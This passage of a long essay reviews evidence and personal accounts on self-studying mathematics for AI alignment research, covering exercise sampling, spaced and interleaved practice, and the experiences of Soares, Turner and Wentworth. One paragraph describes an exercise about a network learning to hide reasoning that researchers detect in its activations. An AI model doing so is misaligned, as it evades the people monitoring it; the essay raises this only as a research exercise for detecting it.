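A third card could fix that by describing the probe and asking which theorem shows that such a change exists. The answer is the theorem's name, which the learner will also need to recall when solving an unfamiliar problem. This match between answers is response congruency, the strongest predictor in Pan and Rickard's full analysis. In *Specializing in Problems We Don’t Understand*, Wentworth suggests similar cards, such as one that describes a problem in everyday language and asks which keywords to search for. The evidence for such cards comes mostly from experiments with words, facts and short passages,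 and the results may not hold for mathematics.

### A standing list of hard problems

Wentworth's main suggestion, in his *Study Guide*, is the more ambitious one of keeping 10 to 20 hard problems in mind and trying each new tool on one of them to practise generalising. His own list once included nuclear fusion, ageing, factoring large integers and beating the financial markets. When he learned linear algebra, he tried to use it to construct investments with uncorrelated returns, and then to factor integers.

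He says this habit helped him see how to solve Proset, a card game in which each card has dots of various colours. The player has to find a group of cards in which every colour appears an even number of times. If one card has red and blue dots, another has blue and green, and a third has red and green, the player can take all three, because each colour appears twice.

The general solution gives each card an unknown that is 1 if the player takes the card and 0 otherwise. Each colour then gives one linear equation with a right-hand side of zero, in an arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0. A standard method from a first linear algebra course solves these equations. The theorem on the flashcards holds in this arithmetic too, so seven cards with six colours always contain a valid group. Wentworth argues that the algebra is routine and the hard part is noticing that the game is a linear algebra problem.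 Gick and Holyoak's results support him on that.

The advice to keep a list of problems predates Wentworth. *12 Favorite Problems* (2024) quotes similar advice from the physicist Richard Feynman, who recommended a dozen problems, and the mathematician Richard Hamming, who thought most great scientists had between 10 and 20. In the quoted passages, neither man says how many people kept such a list and made no progress.

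Several experiments make the technique plausible. Using one tool on fusion and then on finance gives the learner two examples to compare, and comparing examples is what helped with the tumour problem. In four experiments with a geology lecture, students who answered three different application questions about a concept did better on new questions than students who answered the same question three times. In a doctoral thesis, LoGiudice (2020) also sees promise in repeated testing in dissimilar contexts. But rewording a question isn't enough, since Butler found no benefit from it. In another project, varied questions helped in one study but not in the next, where spacing the questions two days apart did improve transfer.

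A list of unsolved problems is also less promising because people transfer more of what they learn when they succeed in practice and then read a good explanation. Somebody who tries linear algebra on integer factorisation will usually fail, and no answer key will explain why. Students in the productive-failure experiments at least got a teacher's explanation afterwards. Wentworth might reply that he wants to practise spotting possible uses, which doesn't require solving anything, but a learner with no feedback may get used to spotting uses that don't work.

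The other difficulty is that someone following the advice starts with a tool they have just learned and looks for a problem that fits it. In research, as in Proset, the problem comes first and the person has to think of the tool. Practice in one direction often fails to help in the other, so starting from the tool may not teach people to find one for a given problem. Wentworth's suggested flashcards do start from the problem, but he says he has never made much use of flashcards or other deliberate exercises outside his courses. He designed the suggested cards to imitate what he had done naturally while working on his own problems.

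None of these experiments gave people a standing list and followed them for months, so the technique remains untested. A fair trial would teach everyone the same linear algebra and have half spend their exercise time on a list while the others did ordinary problems. Months later, both groups would get unfamiliar problems, with no hint about which ones needed linear algebra. The trial would need about 175 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.3 standard deviations.

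The technique takes perhaps twenty minutes per tool, and a learner can reduce both difficulties with little effort. Half of the list could be problems that somebody has already solved, with the solutions set aside until after an attempt. Once a month, the learner could also start with a problem and search everything they studied that month for something that applies to it.

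## How many exercises to do, and which

A standing list has a dozen or so hard problems, while a textbook chapter may have forty easier ones, and few people studying alone will do them all in every chapter. How many they need to do depends on whether they want to find out what they can't do or get better at it. Learners looking for weaknesses should choose exercises at random, because if they pick the ones that look manageable, they will mostly confirm what they already know. Once they know what to work on, they should choose deliberately, since some exercises teach much more than others.

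### Sampling a chapter

Exercise sampling starts by looking for weaknesses and then works on them:

1. Sort the chapter's exercises by topic, drop any topics the target doesn't require, and draw one or two exercises at random from each of the rest.
2. Wait at least a day after reading the chapter. Then attempt the exercises in mixed order, without notes, and finish them all before looking at any solutions.
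3. Mark the answers and classify each failure.
4. Study the part of the chapter that each failure points to, and practise it.
5. A week or two later, try fresh exercises on the same topics.

Two people can get the same exercise wrong for different reasons and need different remedies. Most of the categories below come from Barnett and Ceci's three steps of transfer.

| Failure | How to tell | What to do |
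|---|---|---|
| Careless slip | The learner finds the mistake without help | Nothing, unless it keeps happening |
| Didn't see which method to use | Can solve it after hearing the method's name | Practise on similar-looking problems that need different methods |
| Couldn't recall the method | Knows its name but not how it goes | Reread the pages and make a flashcard |
| Couldn't carry it out | Starts correctly, then gets lost | Study a worked example, then try more problems |
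| Didn't understand the question | Can't explain one of its terms | Go back to the earlier chapter |

The retest needs fresh exercises because someone who repeats an old one may only be remembering its solution. In *Beyond Repetition*, Yadav, Carvalho and colleagues (2024) analysed records from 32 students on a graduate-level course and found that the students generalised their knowledge significantly better with unique questions than with repeated ones.

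### What ten exercises can show

Suppose a learner would fail 20% of a chapter's exercises. The chance of getting a random one right is 0.8, so the chance of getting ten right is 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.11. The learner therefore has about an 89% chance of failing at least one of the ten. In general, a learner who would fail a share *f* of the exercises will fail at least one of *n* random exercises with probability 1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*.

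A learner who gets all ten exercises right might still fail a quarter of the exercises in the chapter. If *f* is the fraction they would fail, the usual 95% upper bound on *f* is the value at which a perfect score would happen only 5% of the time. Solving (1 − *f*)¹⁰ = 0.05 gives *f* = 1 − 0.05^(1/10), or about 26%.

| Exercises tried | Chance of a failure if *f* = 20% | Chance of a failure if *f* = 10% | Upper bound on *f* if all are correct |
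|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 67% | 41% | 45% |
| 10 | 89% | 65% | 26% |
| 20 | 99% | 88% | 14% |
| 30 | 99.9% | 96% | 10% |

Getting the bound down to 5% takes 59 correct answers in a row, and many chapters have fewer exercises than that. A small sample will often reveal a common weakness, but a perfect score on it is only weak evidence that there isn't one.

These figures assume that the learner draws the exercises at random from a large pool, and that doing one doesn't make the next one easier. The size of the pool matters little. If a chapter has forty exercises and the learner would fail eight, a random ten will include at least one of those eight 92% of the time. Learning from one exercise to the next matters more, which is why the learner should leave the solutions until the end.

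The learner also has to mark the answers correctly. Noticing only half of their mistakes in effect halves *f*, and ten exercises will then reveal a 20% failure rate only 65% of the time. Mistakes are especially easy to miss in proofs, because a proof with a gap can look complete to the person who wrote it. Rice points out that proof problems also take too long for many trials, and that textbooks don't label them by skill. After three correct proofs, the upper bound on the failure rate is still 63%.

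Finding one failure is also easier than finding every weak topic. Suppose the forty exercises cover eight topics, with five on each, and the learner can do all of them except the five on one topic. Ten exercises drawn at random from the whole chapter will miss that topic 22% of the time. One exercise from each topic will always find it, which is why the exercises are sorted by topic first.

### A chapter for the linear probe

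A newcomer preparing to reproduce the linear-probe paper might use a linear algebra chapter with nine topics and five exercises on each. The probe doesn't require determinants, so they skip that topic. They do one exercise on each of the other eight, plus a second exercise each on rank and on systems with more unknowns than equations, because those two topics explain why a probe with 4,000 weights can fit 500 random answers.

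Suppose they get eight of the ten right. One mistake is an arithmetic slip that they spot at once. The other is on an exercise that asks for the rank of a matrix with rows (1, 2, 3), (2, 4, 6) and (1, 0, 1). They answer three because the matrix has three rows, but the second row is twice the first, so the rank is two. They forgot that rank counts only linearly independent rows. They can spend an evening reviewing rank and leave the rest of the chapter for later.

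At 15 minutes each, the ten exercises take two and a half hours, while all forty would take ten hours. Four more on rank add another hour. If the newcomer had failed six of the ten, most of the time saved would disappear, and it would make more sense to reread the chapter and do most of its exercises. Three exercises are barely enough for the retest, because someone who still fails half of all rank problems will get all three right one time in eight. With five exercises, the chance of a perfect score falls to one in 32.

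### How much practice a weak topic needs

The best data on how much practice people need come from educational software. *An astonishing regularity in student learning rate* (Koedinger, Carvalho and colleagues, 2023) analysed 1.3 million attempts by nearly 7,000 students in school and college courses, dividing each subject into small components of knowledge. For example, a student who works from left to right will get 2 × 8 − 30 correct but may fail 30 − 2 × 8, which also requires the rule that multiplication comes first. Someone sorting exercises by topic could easily group these two and assume that a right answer to the first shows the student can do the second.

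Koedinger and colleagues modeled the log-odds of a correct answer, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), which is the inverse of the formula that turns a probe's total into a probability. In their model, the log-odds start at a level that depends on the student and the component, and rise by a fixed amount with each attempt. After lectures and reading but before any practice, the typical student got about 65% right, or 0.64 in log-odds. Mastery was defined as 80%, or 1.39, and the typical gain was 0.09 per attempt, so closing the gap of 0.75 would take about eight attempts. The published figure is about seven because it is the median of separate calculations for 27 datasets.

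Students differed much more in where they started than in how fast they improved. A student at the 25th percentile of initial knowledge needed about 13 attempts to reach mastery, and one at the 75th needed about four. Slower learners needed only one more attempt than faster learners, eight rather than seven. In *Replicating an “Astonishing Regularity in Student Learning Rate”*, Simpson, Norberg and Fancsali, who work at Carnegie Learning, found similarly small differences in learning rate among users of the company's software.

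The finding about learning rates now looks less secure. In *Revisiting the Regularity of Student Learning Rate*, Lee, Klotz and colleagues (2026) fitted the same model to 26 of the datasets and reproduced the original results. They then refitted it using only each student's first ten attempts at each component. In the 20 datasets where they could make the comparison, the estimated variation in learning rates rose by a median of 118%, while the variation in initial knowledge barely changed. The typical gain per attempt also rose, from 0.088 to 0.126, which would lower the rough estimate from eight attempts to six.

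One likely reason is that people learn most from their first few attempts. Another is that the software often moves successful students on, so long records come disproportionately from struggling students. Lee and colleagues don't try to decide between these explanations. In four of the nine datasets where they could analyse long records separately, students who made more than ten attempts at a component hardly improved on average. A learner who has done ten rank problems without getting better should probably stop and look for a different explanation of rank.

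Seven attempts aren't equivalent to seven textbook exercises, because an attempt was often a single step and one long exercise can practise several components. The software corrected mistakes immediately and offered help on demand, so a learner with only a textbook may need more practice. A student who has reached 80% still fails one problem in five, as in the sampling example, so one or two failures in ten are no reason to restart a chapter.

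### Extra practice in one sitting

The attempts also don't need to come one after another. In psychology, *overlearning* means continuing to practise a skill in the same session after mastering it. Rohrer and Taylor (2006), in *The Effects of Overlearning and Distributed Practise on the Retention of Mathematics*, tested it alongside their experiment on spacing out ten counting problems. They taught 100 students to count the different orderings of a string of letters such as abbbcc, which has 60. Half of the students then did nine problems, and the other half did three of those nine, with the researchers varying which three.

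The two groups averaged 67% and 69% after one week, and 27% and 28% after four weeks. The six extra problems made no visible difference, although students got 95% of them right. The analysis left out the 12 students who had solved fewer than two of their first three problems, so the result doesn't apply to people who are still struggling. With the remaining 88 students, the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a benefit of about 0.6 standard deviations, and a lower chance of detecting a smaller one.

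Overlearning helps for a short time. A 1992 meta-analysis found an average effect size of 0.75, but only seven of its 51 comparisons tested people more than a week later. In one older experiment, students who studied a biology passage three times as much as others scored twice as high after two days but only 7% higher after 19 days. Rohrer and Taylor recommend doing three or four problems on each new concept and spending the rest of the session on earlier topics.

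Of these studies, Rohrer and Taylor's experiment comes closest to testing exercise sampling directly. Students who did three of the nine problems remembered about as much as those who did all nine. But the same method solved every problem, so students who did fewer couldn't miss a topic. Neither Rohrer and Taylor nor Koedinger and colleagues compared doing ten varied exercises from a chapter with doing all forty, so their results don't show how much a learner would lose by stopping at ten.

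### Reading a solution or trying another problem

After failing an exercise, a learner can study worked examples or keep trying problems. In Fazio's results with fractions, examples worked better at first and recall worked better after a delay. But Yeo and Fazio (2017) later found, in *The Optimal Learning Strategy Depends on Learning Goals and Processes*, that repeated testing taught a new procedure better than repeatedly studying worked examples when students practised on identical problems, and worse when the problems differed. According to Matuschak's summary of the full article, testing gave better results on new problems only after a longer delay, and only if students had practised on identical problems.

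*Content Matters* (Rachatasumrit, Carvalho and colleagues) offers an explanation based on computer models of learning. Recall helps people memorise, while examples help with induction, or working out a general rule from particular cases. People can memorise the steps of a problem they practise repeatedly, but when each problem is different they have to find the rule, and a solution shows them where to look.

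Newer experiments fit this explanation less well. The Learning Scientists' *Retrieval Practice vs. Worked Examples* describes one in which examples beat recall practice only when the recall practice repeated the same items. Students who attempted several different problems with the same rule also learned to solve new ones, although this took the longest. Both sets of experiments suggest that people need to see a rule applied in several cases, but their results differ on whether attempting the problems works as well as reading the solutions.

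A learner can also combine studying worked examples with solving problems. *Retrieval Practice in Stepwise Worked Examples Improves Learning* tested a method in which students see a worked solution one step at a time and try to carry out each step before it appears. According to its abstract, earlier studies that added whole practice problems to worked examples had found no benefit, and many gave students no chance to restudy the example after failing. A newcomer can do this with a worked solution for finding the rank of a matrix by covering it with a sheet of paper and predicting each row operation before uncovering it. Because of the expertise reversal effect, they should switch to ordinary problems once the predictions become easy.

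### Mixing the types

The sampling procedure mixes topics because textbooks usually don't. In *Spaced and Interleaved Mathematics Practice*, Rohrer and Hartwig describe a survey of six popular American seventh-grade textbooks. In five of them, students could solve more than 80% of the problems with the same strategy as the problem before. Grouping problems this way lets students practise a method without practising how to choose one. For example, *x*³ − *x* = 0 can be solved by factoring, while *x*² − *x* − 1 = 0 needs the quadratic formula. A student who has just read a lesson on the quadratic formula doesn't have to notice the difference.

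Brunmair and Richter (*Similarity matters*, 2019) pooled 59 studies of interleaving and found an average benefit of *g* = 0.42. For mathematics it was 0.34, which puts the average student who interleaved ahead of about 63% of those who practised in blocks. The benefit was larger when the types of problem were easy to confuse. One theory is that interleaving draws attention to the differences between types, while practising in blocks draws attention to what examples of one type have in common. In studies that used words, blocks worked better (*g* = −0.39).

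A large classroom trial by Rohrer and colleagues in 2020 found a bigger effect. They randomly assigned 54 seventh-grade classes, with 787 students, to worksheets of mostly interleaved or mostly blocked problems. Both groups did the same problems over several months, followed by the same mixed review. On a surprise test a month later, the interleaved classes scored 61% and the others 38%. IES, the research arm of the US Department of Education, reports the difference as *d* = 0.83. Interleaving also spaces out each type of problem, so the trial can't separate the effects of mixing and spacing.

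A larger attempt to repeat the trial has found a smaller benefit so far. In *Scaling Interleaved Mathematics Practice*, Matlen reports preliminary results from 813 students in 51 classes across eight school districts, working on a digital platform. The benefit was *g* = 0.18, about a fifth of the original effect and just short of statistical significance. Results from one of the three planned groups of students are still to come. Mixing problems takes a learner almost no extra effort, so even this smaller benefit is a reason to do it, though these results don't support expecting a 23-point gain.

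Beginners may need to practice one type of problem at a time first. In *Practice Made Perfect*, Ruitenburg (2025) concluded from three classroom experiments and a meta-analysis that retrieval, spacing and interleaving work in mathematics only if students have already learned the material well enough. For mixed practice, Rohrer and Hartwig suggest that teachers take one problem from each of about a dozen textbook assignments, which is almost the same as sampling. They stress that students should see the solution to every problem soon after trying it, because they get more problems wrong in mixed practice.

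### Which exercises teach the most

Once learners know what to work on, the quality of an exercise matters more than how well it represents the chapter. In *On choosing exercises*, Evan Chen separates exercises that check whether students understand something from those that help them understand it. He thinks most courses assign too many of the first kind. He bases his advice on taking many courses and on writing the *Napkin*, an introduction to higher mathematics.

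He recommends exercises that are concrete, enjoyable and not too tricky. Students can often prove a general statement by unwinding definitions without learning much, but with a specific example they almost have to look at it. He once proved a general theorem in algebraic geometry on paper, but felt that he understood the ideas only after computing the functions on one particular shape with a point removed. He also judges an exercise by how likely the student is to remember it later. More than once he has looked up a result and found that he had already solved it as an exercise.

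A reader asked for examples from linear algebra or real analysis, and the one reply came from combinatorics. For the newcomer, this exercise might qualify:

*A probe has four weights and no constant. Its three training sentences have activations (1, 0, 2, 1), (0, 1, 1, 1) and (1, 1, 3, 2). The first two sentences are true and the third is false. Can any weights give the true sentences a positive total and the false one a negative total?*

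The answer is no, because the third list of activations is the sum of the first two, so its total must be positive if theirs are. The newcomer will probably expect a yes, since there are more weights than sentences. Adding a constant does make the answer yes. For example, weights of −2, −2, 0 and 0 with a constant of 3 give totals of 1, 1 and −1. The newcomer's flashcard says that 500 equations are "almost always" independent, and this exercise shows what happens when they aren't.

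Chen was advising teachers, who already know the subject. A learner often can't tell which exercises will be enlightening until they've done them. Problem sets from a good university course are a reasonable substitute for choosing exercises alone, because someone who knows the subject selected them. Chen also wants teachers to write full solutions, especially to hard problems, because beginners can't yet fill in the details.

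### Exercises without an answer key

Exercises in alignment itself rarely come with solutions. Richard Ngo's *Alignment research exercises* lists a few dozen, rated from one to three stars for difficulty. Some cover standard machine learning knowledge, and others are open research questions. Ngo hadn't tried to solve them all, so he warns that the ratings may be well off. He asks readers to contribute answers and tells them to keep asking whether each exercise is useful.

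The sampling arithmetic doesn't work here, since a learner who can't mark an answer can't count failures. The learner can still check some answers, though. In one exercise, two men have three gloves each, and any two gloves make a pair that sells for $5. The learner has to find the *core*, which is every way of dividing the money that leaves nobody better off leaving the group. Each man can sell one pair for $5 alone, and together they can sell three pairs for $15. The core is therefore every split of the $15 that gives each man at least $5, and the learner can test any proposed split against the definition.

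In other cases, an experiment can provide the check. One two-star exercise is about training a network to avoid some piece of thinking that researchers can detect in its activations. The network might learn to do the same thinking in a form they can't detect. The task is to come up with a toy example and an experiment that would reveal whether this had happened. A newcomer who can train probes could try a small version and learn something from the result, though the wrong probe could miss thinking that is still there.

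Learners need other people for the more conceptual questions. One exercise asks why cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which an AI system learns what a person wants by interacting with them, doesn't solve the alignment problem. One reader followed the link to an answer, had great difficulty seeing how it was relevant, and posted a different one.

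## Researchers who learned mathematics from textbooks

Most experiments on learning last a few weeks, but preparing for theoretical research can take years, so much of the evidence about the full process comes from people who went through it and wrote about it. Nate Soares, Alex Turner and John Wentworth studied a great deal of mathematics from textbooks and went on to do alignment research. Soares began with a reading list from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley that worked on the theory of making very capable AI systems safe. Turner began with the guide that later replaced that list.

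### What the MIRI list was for

Louie Helm wrote *Course recommendations for Friendliness researchers* for people who wanted to work on what MIRI then called Friendly AI. He first assumed this was mostly a programming problem, but came to see it as mostly a mathematical one because nobody had yet worked out much of the theory of, for example, how a system can reason about itself. The list covers 22 subjects, from cognitive science and linear algebra to model theory and category theory.

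It also helped MIRI find recruits. Helm asked anyone who already knew most of the material to contact him, and said such people rarely did. He was guessing what future research would need, and some readers disagreed. One, who had a computer science degree, thought a cursory knowledge of most of the computing topics was enough at that stage, and would have added cryptography.

### Seven books in eighteen weeks

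In August 2013, Soares was a programmer at Google. He had degrees in computer science and economics, had won regional mathematics competitions at school, and had taken two university mathematics courses outside computer science. In *The mechanics of my recent productivity* (2014), he reports that he then studied for slightly under 500 hours over eighteen weeks while keeping his job. He read seven textbooks and finished five.

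| Book | How much he read | His later judgement or advice |
|---|---|---|
| *Heuristics and Biases* | All | Useful personally, but not very relevant to MIRI's research |
| *Cognitive Science* | All | Not very relevant to MIRI's research |
| *Basic Category Theory for Computer Scientists* | All | Left him somewhat overconfident |
| *Naïve Set Theory* | All | Also left him overconfident, but a good book to read first |
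| *Model Theory* | First half | Read two chapters, after the other logic books |
| *Computability and Logic* | All | Read it second |
| *The Logic of Provability* | First half | None given |

He read, did exercises, and wrote out the hard parts in his own words. When he couldn't solve an exercise, he put it aside and came back to it. If he still couldn't solve it, he restated the problem and everything relevant to it, which at least showed him what to ask on a mathematics website. He skipped exercises that looked tedious if he was sure he knew the material. He also reviewed most of the books and summarised two of MIRI's research papers, and thought the summaries did a lot to keep him from glossing over things.

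In December he went to a MIRI workshop on logic, probability and reflection. He was invited for two days, with the option of staying longer if things went well. He stayed, and helped Benja Fallenstein discover a result about *tiling agents*, AI systems that can modify themselves while remaining confident that the new version will behave as intended. MIRI made him a research associate within weeks, then a full-time researcher, and later its executive director. The books prepared him to contribute, but he also had a collaborator and was at a workshop with others thinking about the same problems.

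The pace was hard on him. His performance at Google slipped from "exemplary" to "good", he lost a little weight, and he twice caught himself grinding his teeth in his sleep. He planned to slow down.

Soares says he remembered most of what he studied and checked his understanding against that of others at the workshop. He wrote this within a month of finishing, so it doesn't show how much he would have remembered two years later without using the material.

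### Three passes through *Model Theory*

Model theory is the branch of logic that studies which mathematical structures make a given set of sentences true. In *On learning difficult things* (2013), written after about ten weeks of study, Soares describes *Model Theory* as the first textbook in which he had finished a chapter and understood nothing. Each chapter took him about three passes:

1. On the first, he looked up unfamiliar words and symbols and checked the proofs one step at a time. He came away believing the theorems without understanding them.
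2. On the second, he could see what the theorems meant, but they seemed to come in a random order.
3. On the third, he saw what problem the theorems solved and why anyone would want to prove them. The next chapter then began to look like a natural continuation.

Soares hadn't expected rereading to help so much. His experience doesn't conflict with the experiments that favoured recall over rereading, because the students in them could already understand a passage about sea otters and only had to remember it, while he was still trying to understand the book.

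Explaining the material helped too. When he couldn't do the exercises after reading a chapter, he explained the ideas in a text file, sketching each proof in his own words and trying to say why it mattered. Exercises that had seemed unapproachable often became easy.

Much of the difficulty came from never having practised formal logic. He was familiar with it but had many small misconceptions to clear up before he could follow the book. When he later read *Computability and Logic*, he concluded in his *Book Review* of it that reading five of its chapters first would have made *Model Theory* quite a bit easier. For example, *Computability and Logic* spends a chapter proving the compactness theorem, while *Model Theory* spends about a paragraph. According to the theorem, if every finite subset of a set of first-order sentences has a *model*, which is a structure in which all the sentences in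 that subset are true, then the whole set has one.

His experience gives some support to both sides of the argument about prerequisites. He advises people to read the easier logic textbook before *Model Theory*, the reverse of what he did. But he thinks struggling with *Model Theory* first was an efficient way to learn logic and model theory together, because the logic textbook was then "a cakewalk". He couldn't know how long the two books would have taken in the other order. He noticed that he spent only 30–50% of his study time on *Model Theory* actually studying, compared with his guess of about 80% for his usual studying.

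A book that Soares found easy could be too hard for someone else. When a sixteen-year-old asked whether school mathematics was enough for *Computability and Logic*, Soares replied that it definitely was. Another reader had followed the first chapter but gave up because they couldn't do even the first exercise.

### Hours lost to small mistakes

Soares lost many hours by misreading something, such as missing a disjunction (an "or"), or by misremembering a definition. Somebody looking over his shoulder could have corrected him in ten seconds. To ask on a website, he would have had to explain the whole context first, and he felt silly asking such basic questions, so he usually reread everything.

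His main advice is therefore to study with a friend. The friend doesn't need to know more, as long as they make different mistakes. If two people each independently misread one line in twenty, they will both misread the same line only once in 400 lines. In practice, a confusing sentence may well mislead them both, so the benefit would be smaller. Soares hadn't followed this advice, because he knew nobody with the time or patience to read along, so his account is good evidence that studying alone wasted his time, but not that a partner would have helped.

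### A textbook a month, mostly forgotten

Turner was a graduate student in 2018 when he took up alignment and started working through *A Guide to MIRI's Research*, which Soares had written to replace Helm's list. Turner's series of reviews, *Becoming Stronger*, had covered eight textbooks by January 2019, including two volumes on analysis and books on linear algebra, statistics and reinforcement learning. At first he read about one a month, doing dozens of exercises and thinking hard about why each definition was the way it was, but he later slowed down.

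He had hurt his wrists typing and had become somewhat depressed, and until late 2020 he blamed the injury for his loss of interest. In *Lessons I've Learned from Self-Teaching*, he suspects instead that part of him had noticed he was wasting his time. He had learned to read and write proofs but had forgotten 95% of the content. When he returned to a graph theory textbook after four months, he barely remembered the third he had read.

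The 95% is an impression, since Turner didn't test himself. A failed interview in early 2020 is firmer evidence. The interviewer asked him for the integral of *x* log *x*, which takes one step of integration by parts:

∫ *x* log *x* d*x* = (*x*²/2) log *x* − ∫ (*x*/2) d*x* = (*x*²/2) log *x* − *x*²/4 + a constant

He had revised calculus the previous spring and still couldn't integrate *x* log *x*. One reader who had also forgotten the formula found the answer another way. The derivative of *x*² log *x* is 2*x* log *x* + *x*, so half of *x*² log *x* is nearly right, and subtracting *x*²/4 removes the extra *x*/2 from the derivative. That reader thought the failure had more to do with understanding than with memory, but it probably had something to do with both, because a person has to remember that this sort of guess is worth trying.

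Turner did stay fluent in real analysis, which he used regularly in his research. Similarly, people in Bahrick and Hall's study who went on to calculus kept their school algebra.

He had once used Anki to learn 2,136 Japanese characters in 90 days, but he had never tried it for mathematics because he had failed to memorise dozens of lines of pseudocode with it. In late 2020 he began making mathematical cards and went back to reading textbooks for about an hour a day. He later reported reviewing cards on 362 days of one year, for an average of 19 minutes a day by Anki's count, or about 115 hours in total.

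When Turner first wrote that he remembered what was on his cards, he had been making them for a few months at most. His later report shows that he kept up the habit and thought it worthwhile, but it includes no measure of what he remembered. He also admits that he will probably never use some of this mathematics in his research. He doesn't mind, because remembering it with Anki takes little effort, but 115 hours is a lot for someone with six months to prepare.

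Other people tried Anki and dropped it. One reader, reviewing Turner's post later, endorsed the rest of its main advice but had never got spaced repetition to work, despite several attempts that each tried to fix earlier problems. Another studied one or two hundred cards fairly consistently for months but often didn't retain the material. A third kept giving up after trying to turn nearly every sentence into a card, a problem that making fewer cards could fix.

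### Easier books, several at once, and not to the end

Turner also recommends reading easy books, even if hard ones make the reader feel clever. Someone who studies fluid mechanics without knowing partial differential equations has to learn the mathematics, the physics and how both apply to real water at once. A simple book on Archimedes' principle, with no calculus, would teach the last of these separately. Turner thinks it is harder to learn several missing prerequisites together than one at a time, which cognitive load theory also predicts.

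Readers of easy books have to accept some simplification. Turner once got stuck in the second chapter of a high school chemistry textbook because he wanted to know why electrons can have only certain energies, which takes quantum mechanics to explain. He gradually stopped reading the book, and now thinks he should have noted his confusion and carried on.

He also suggests reading several textbooks at once, so an idea has time to settle before the next chapter builds on it. The experiments on spacing give this some support, because it spreads out the work on each subject. Each book takes longer to finish, but this matters less because Turner advises against finishing most of them. He used to complete every textbook, partly so he could say so on his résumé. He now thinks a reader can get about 80% of the benefit from 20–40% of the concepts and exercises.

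The percentages are a rule of thumb. One reader pointed out that they are hard to apply, because people tend to skip the hardest exercises and the ones they finish aren't necessarily the important ones. Turner is also too optimistic in assuring readers that they will know if they miss a crucial concept, since the newcomer who trusts a probe's perfect training score has missed one without knowing it.

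### Preparation as a way to put off research

In *Looking back on my alignment PhD* (2022), Turner was more critical of his early studies. He writes that he learned analysis, geometry and topology partly because he felt he owed a debt until he knew as much as the researchers he admired. A list of prerequisites also gave him an obvious next step, without which he would have felt adrift. In 2019 another researcher, Daniel Filan, suggested that he set out a picture of the whole alignment problem, but Turner thought it made more sense to read more papers first. He now calls this a rationalisation, since nobody ever feels ready for it.

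Turner did produce research in these years, including a mathematical account of why AI systems with many different goals would tend to seek power. Two of his papers earned spotlights at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and he later became a research scientist at Google DeepMind. He is proud of the mathematics he learned, but thinks he should have stopped working on power-seeking much earlier, because the work was comfortable and unlikely to solve the alignment problem. One commenter disagreed, saying they often sent the power-seeking paper to machine-learning researchers to explain the danger. This disagreement makes it hard to judge from Turner's publications how well his studies served him.

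Another commenter thought most of these "mistakes" were normal stages of a PhD. When beginners are confused by an expert's paper, they are usually the ones who have misunderstood it, and catching up with established researchers is a reasonable way to learn what the field knows. This commenter worried that newcomers would read Turner's regrets and try to skip these stages. Turner was writing after four years of study, and he couldn't know whether he would have managed the harder questions in 2018.

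### Wentworth's case for breadth

Wentworth's *Study Guide* recommends much more material than either Soares or Turner had read. Wentworth took five or six years to learn most of it, from high school to the end of college. He thinks people would need better study materials to cut that by more than a year or two.

He recommends breadth because each further course on a subject teaches less than the last. After one or two, a person knows what questions people in the field ask and what to look up. He also argues that if a field's own tools could solve a problem, somebody would probably have solved it already. An unsolved problem is therefore likely to need a tool from another field, and nobody knows in advance which one. He traces his main ideas about alignment to many different subjects. Scott Garrabrant, whose advice Soares includes in the MIRI guide, likewise found introductory classes helpful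 in every subfield of mathematics and later classes much less so.

Although Wentworth recommends a great deal of study, he would skip many formal prerequisites, including the standard courses in analysis, abstract algebra and topology. He thinks these courses spend a lot of time on dull material and that intermediate courses usually review the useful parts. A student could learn the analysis they need in a course on mathematical finance or numerical methods. He does insist on calculus, probability, the ability to write proofs, and linear algebra, which took him three textbooks and four courses to learn well.

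Wentworth also studied most of these subjects because they were relevant to problems that interested him, and he practised by trying them out on those problems. This is close to backchaining, but with many targets at once, including the hard problems on his standing list. He tells readers that they don't need to study everything, and that the advice isn't for people who already struggle with a normal course load.

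Some readers would have skipped different subjects. One found abstract algebra very useful for a few general ideas, such as that a symmetry is whatever stays the same under certain operations, but wished somebody would teach such ideas without the rest of the course. Another thought that nobody could cover the whole list in a reasonable time and that a beginner should look for a mentor instead.

Four years later, a reader returned to the guide and realised that they had studied much of what it recommends. They wrote that they had enjoyed it, found it very useful for modelling the world, and would add category theory. They didn't yet know whether any of it would help to improve the world, and they didn't mention any research that came of it.

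### Too much background, or too little?

Thomas Kwa objects to this kind of preparation in *Build knowledge base first or backchain*. After about a year of his own study, he thought that working through Wentworth's guide was "too much background before contact with the problem". He was concerned less with the hours than with the lack of practice in making ideas precise or deciding to drop them. A theorist who wants an AI system to be conservative, for example, has to work out exactly what that means or abandon the idea. Books on economics or dynamical systems may suggest possibilities, but Kwa expects that someone without this practice will prove useless theorems.

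He would start with what he considered the obvious prerequisites, linear algebra, basic probability and algorithms, then read papers and learn everything else as it came up. He already knew most of those three subjects, so a newcomer would need more time than he did to follow his advice.

CharlesRW, another contributor, admits to a bias towards foundations. He accepts that starting from a problem saves time and gives direct experience of research. But he worries that people who learn a tool only while using it may base their understanding on an untypical example and then struggle to use the tool elsewhere. The newcomer might learn the dot product only as the sum that a probe computes from its weights and the activations. They might not realise that it also helps to measure how closely two vectors point in the same direction, which they would need to compare two probes. A textbook reader may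 instead see only typical examples, and CharlesRW recommends playing with the material to avoid this.

Neither contributor offers evidence beyond his own experience, but Gick and Holyoak found that a second story helped students apply a principle, which gives CharlesRW some support. A backchainer could get some of that benefit with little extra work by looking for another use of each new tool before going back to the paper.

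The two men give similar advice for different reasons. Both would learn linear algebra and probability early and leave most other subjects until they need them. In *Reflections on my first year of AI safety research*, a newcomer who went on to study the internals of models writes that linear algebra was useful for the work, but that the textbook, *Linear Algebra Done Right*, which Turner had also read, was far more rigorous and time-consuming than necessary.

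### Memory, selection and a changed field

Soares wrote down his difficulties while he was having them, which is probably why his notes record so many wasted hours. Turner explained his loss of interest afterwards. He rejected his first explanation because his introspection had misled him, but he reached the second by introspection too. He also started using Anki for mathematics at around the time his wrists recovered, which took about two years, so better health may partly explain his return to textbooks.

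People also change their minds about how much they have learned. One reader of Wentworth's guide praised an interactive logic textbook for giving them "a very thorough foundation", but came back two years later and was amused to have thought so.

Selection bias is a more serious problem. Suppose 500 people work through a list of textbooks and 2% become researchers, while 50 people start from papers and 10% do. If every successful researcher writes about it, there will be ten success stories about textbooks and five about papers, even though starting from papers worked five times as often. These numbers are invented, but none of the three writers reports how many people started the same books and gave up.

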